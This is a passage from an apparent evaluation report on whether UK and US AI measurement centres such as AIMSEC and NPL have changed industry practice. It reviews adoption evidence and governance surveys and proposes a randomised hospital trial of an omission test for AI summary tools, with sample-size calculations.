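- **MARS.** There seem to be no public figures for downloads or users of AIMSEC's testing software. Downloads would be weak evidence anyway, because automated systems can download the same program many times a day. Test results from an outside laboratory that used MARS would be more convincing.

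The British harness Inspect shows that useful testing software can visibly attract users in less than a decade. Within 14 months of its release by AISI, outside contributors had written the more than 70 tests in the collection that Abbas and colleagues maintained. However, Inspect had an advantage because AISI was already running its own tests on it, and people who write tests differ from hospitals that buy AI.

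### What surveys of AI risk management can show

Surveys of companies might find organisations that use NIST's AI RMF without saying so publicly, but there seems to be no recent public survey of how many organisations use it. The available figures concern AI governance more generally.

Risk & Insurance's *AI Training Surges Across Organizations, but Governance Frameworks Lag Behind* (2026) reports on a survey of more than 1,200 businesses worldwide by Gallagher, an insurance broker. Of these businesses, 43% had not implemented "formal AI risk management frameworks", while 62% had given employees AI training. A formal framework could mean NIST's, an international standard or a policy the company wrote itself.

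ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) is less direct evidence on whether AI measurement centres change practice. In the survey, 36% of respondents were confident that their organisation could detect AI-powered misinformation, and 11% strongly agreed that organisations pay enough attention to ethical standards for AI. ISACA is a professional association that sells training and credentials in AI audit and risk, so it has an interest in publicising such gaps.

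Even a good survey of AI RMF use would provide little evidence of AIMSEC's effect on practice. NIST published the framework in 2023, more than a year before the award, so AIMSEC can't have influenced companies that adopted it immediately. A company can also follow the framework without using any of AIMSEC's tests. And people may wrongly believe they have adopted a practice, as many fingerprint examiners did when asked about their reports.

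There is firmer evidence that the framework itself has influenced an industry. Choong and colleagues note that the US financial sector has completed its own AI risk management framework, whose structure aligns with NIST's. This shows that a public framework can spread voluntarily, at least in an industry with a long tradition of managing risk, but it doesn't show how many banks follow the sector's framework.

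Questions about specific practices would be more useful. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024) reports a survey of 1,000 organisations in 20 industries on the measures they had taken against particular risks, such as discrimination and unreliable results. The survey dates from around the start of AIMSEC's award, so researchers could repeat it to see what has changed. To connect a change to a centre, they would also have to ask where each organisation got its method, and preferably read its latest test report.

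### Evidence of better decisions

AIMSEC's activity record describes no case in which its methods led to a better purchase or helped someone avoid a failure. NPL's contract does not require it to look for such cases.

It is difficult to link a particular use of AI in medicine to patients' later health, as Choong and colleagues point out. But a researcher could find out much sooner whether a hospital that tested AI tools for omissions bought one with fewer of them.

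Researchers would need to choose the measure carefully, because a total score can improve while the result that matters gets worse. *The Model Says Walk* tested an instruction that told Llama 4 Scout to list the conditions necessary for reaching its goal before it answered. On one set of questions, overall accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but accuracy on the questions with an unstated requirement, which the instruction was meant to help with, fell from 67% to 57%. A company that looked only at the total would have adopted a change that made the original problem worse.

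### Failure to translate, or too little time?

The limited evidence could mean that the centres don't turn research into practice, or that they haven't had enough time and nobody has measured what they have achieved.

The better explanation for NPL is that its centre is too new for companies to have adopted its methods. NPL's contract is eight months old, and it introduced the centre's first programme of work at the official launch in November. The centre is still developing its methods.

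AIMSEC has had more than two years to change practice. Most of its papers on test design date from 2026, and MARS came out in late September, so lack of time explains much of the silence about them. It explains less of the silence about the 2025 papers. A lack of money for partner organisations may also have held the centre back. But AIMSEC has interviewed bank staff, trained practitioners and released software, so it is at least trying to reach users.

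If AIMSEC knew of a satisfied user, it would have good reason to say so, especially with its award due to end. The absence of a name is therefore some evidence against widespread use, though not much. Suppose a centre whose methods were spreading had a 40% chance of naming a user publicly within two years, and one whose methods weren't spreading had no chance. For someone who began with even odds, hearing of no user would lower the probability that the methods were spreading from 50% to

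$$\frac{0.5\times 0.6}{0.5\times 0.6+0.5\times 1}=37.5\%$$

Weak demand for independent tests could also explain the lack of evidence that AIMSEC has changed practice, even if AIMSEC did everything well. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), which AIMSEC helped to fund, is based on an online survey of 960 people in the US, nearly all of them users of generative AI. Most said AI companies, regulators and government should deal with AI's potential harms, and few named researchers or auditors. If customers don't ask for independent tests, a vendor has less reason to pay for them.

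Saying that it is too early to judge could excuse any result unless it comes with a deadline. Inspect's record suggests that outside testers should have contributed to MARS or published results from it by the end of November 2027, when MARS will be 14 months old. By then, the scenario method will have been public for 18 months, and at least one bank should have used it. If neither has happened, lack of time will be a much less convincing explanation.

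### A trial with hospitals

A centre could learn more by offering a method to hospitals in random order. For example, it could recruit hospitals that plan to buy an AI summary tool within a year, then draw lots to decide which get a ready-made omission test now, with an analyst to help run it, and which get it after they have bought a tool. Recruitment should be easier because every hospital eventually gets the test.

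The researchers would then check each stage:

1. For uptake, they read the purchasing documents to see whether the hospital ran the test. They don't rely on what managers remember.
2. For the decision, they record which tool the hospital bought, or whether it decided not to buy one.
3. For the outcome, two clinicians check 100 summaries from each hospital's chosen tool, without knowing which group the hospital was in.

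The main comparison should include every hospital that received the early offer, even those that ignored it. Hospitals that choose to run the test may already be more careful buyers, so comparing only them with the rest would overstate the method's effect.

The number of hospitals needed depends heavily on uptake. If *σ* is the standard deviation of omission rates across hospitals and *d* is the average difference between the groups, the usual formula for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is

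$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{d^2}\quad\text{hospitals in each group}$$

Suppose *σ* is 8 percentage points, and running the test leads a hospital to choose a tool with an omission rate 6 points lower. If 90% of the hospitals with the early offer run it, compared with 10% of the others, the average difference between the groups is 0.8 × 6, or 4.8 points, and the trial needs about 44 hospitals in each group. If only half of those with the offer run it, the difference falls to 2.4 points and the trial needs about 174 in each group. Paying for the analysts could therefore be cheaper than recruiting more hospitals.

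Checking the summaries would be feasible. If two clinicians each spent two minutes per summary, they would need a total of about seven hours per hospital, or roughly 590 hours for 88 hospitals. Recruiting hospitals would be harder because many belong to chains that buy one tool for all their sites. The lottery would have to assign whole chains, so the trial would need more hospitals.

Vendors could also make the method's effect harder to detect. If early tests showed that a popular tool often left out allergies, its maker might fix the problem for every customer. Hospitals without the test would benefit too, so the two groups would look alike even though the method had worked. The researchers should therefore keep the original version of each tool where they can and test it again alongside the updated one.

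A pilot with ten hospitals in each group would be too small to measure the effect on omissions, but it could show whether offering hospitals the test leads them to run it. If nine hospitals ran the test in the group that was offered it and one did in the other group, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.
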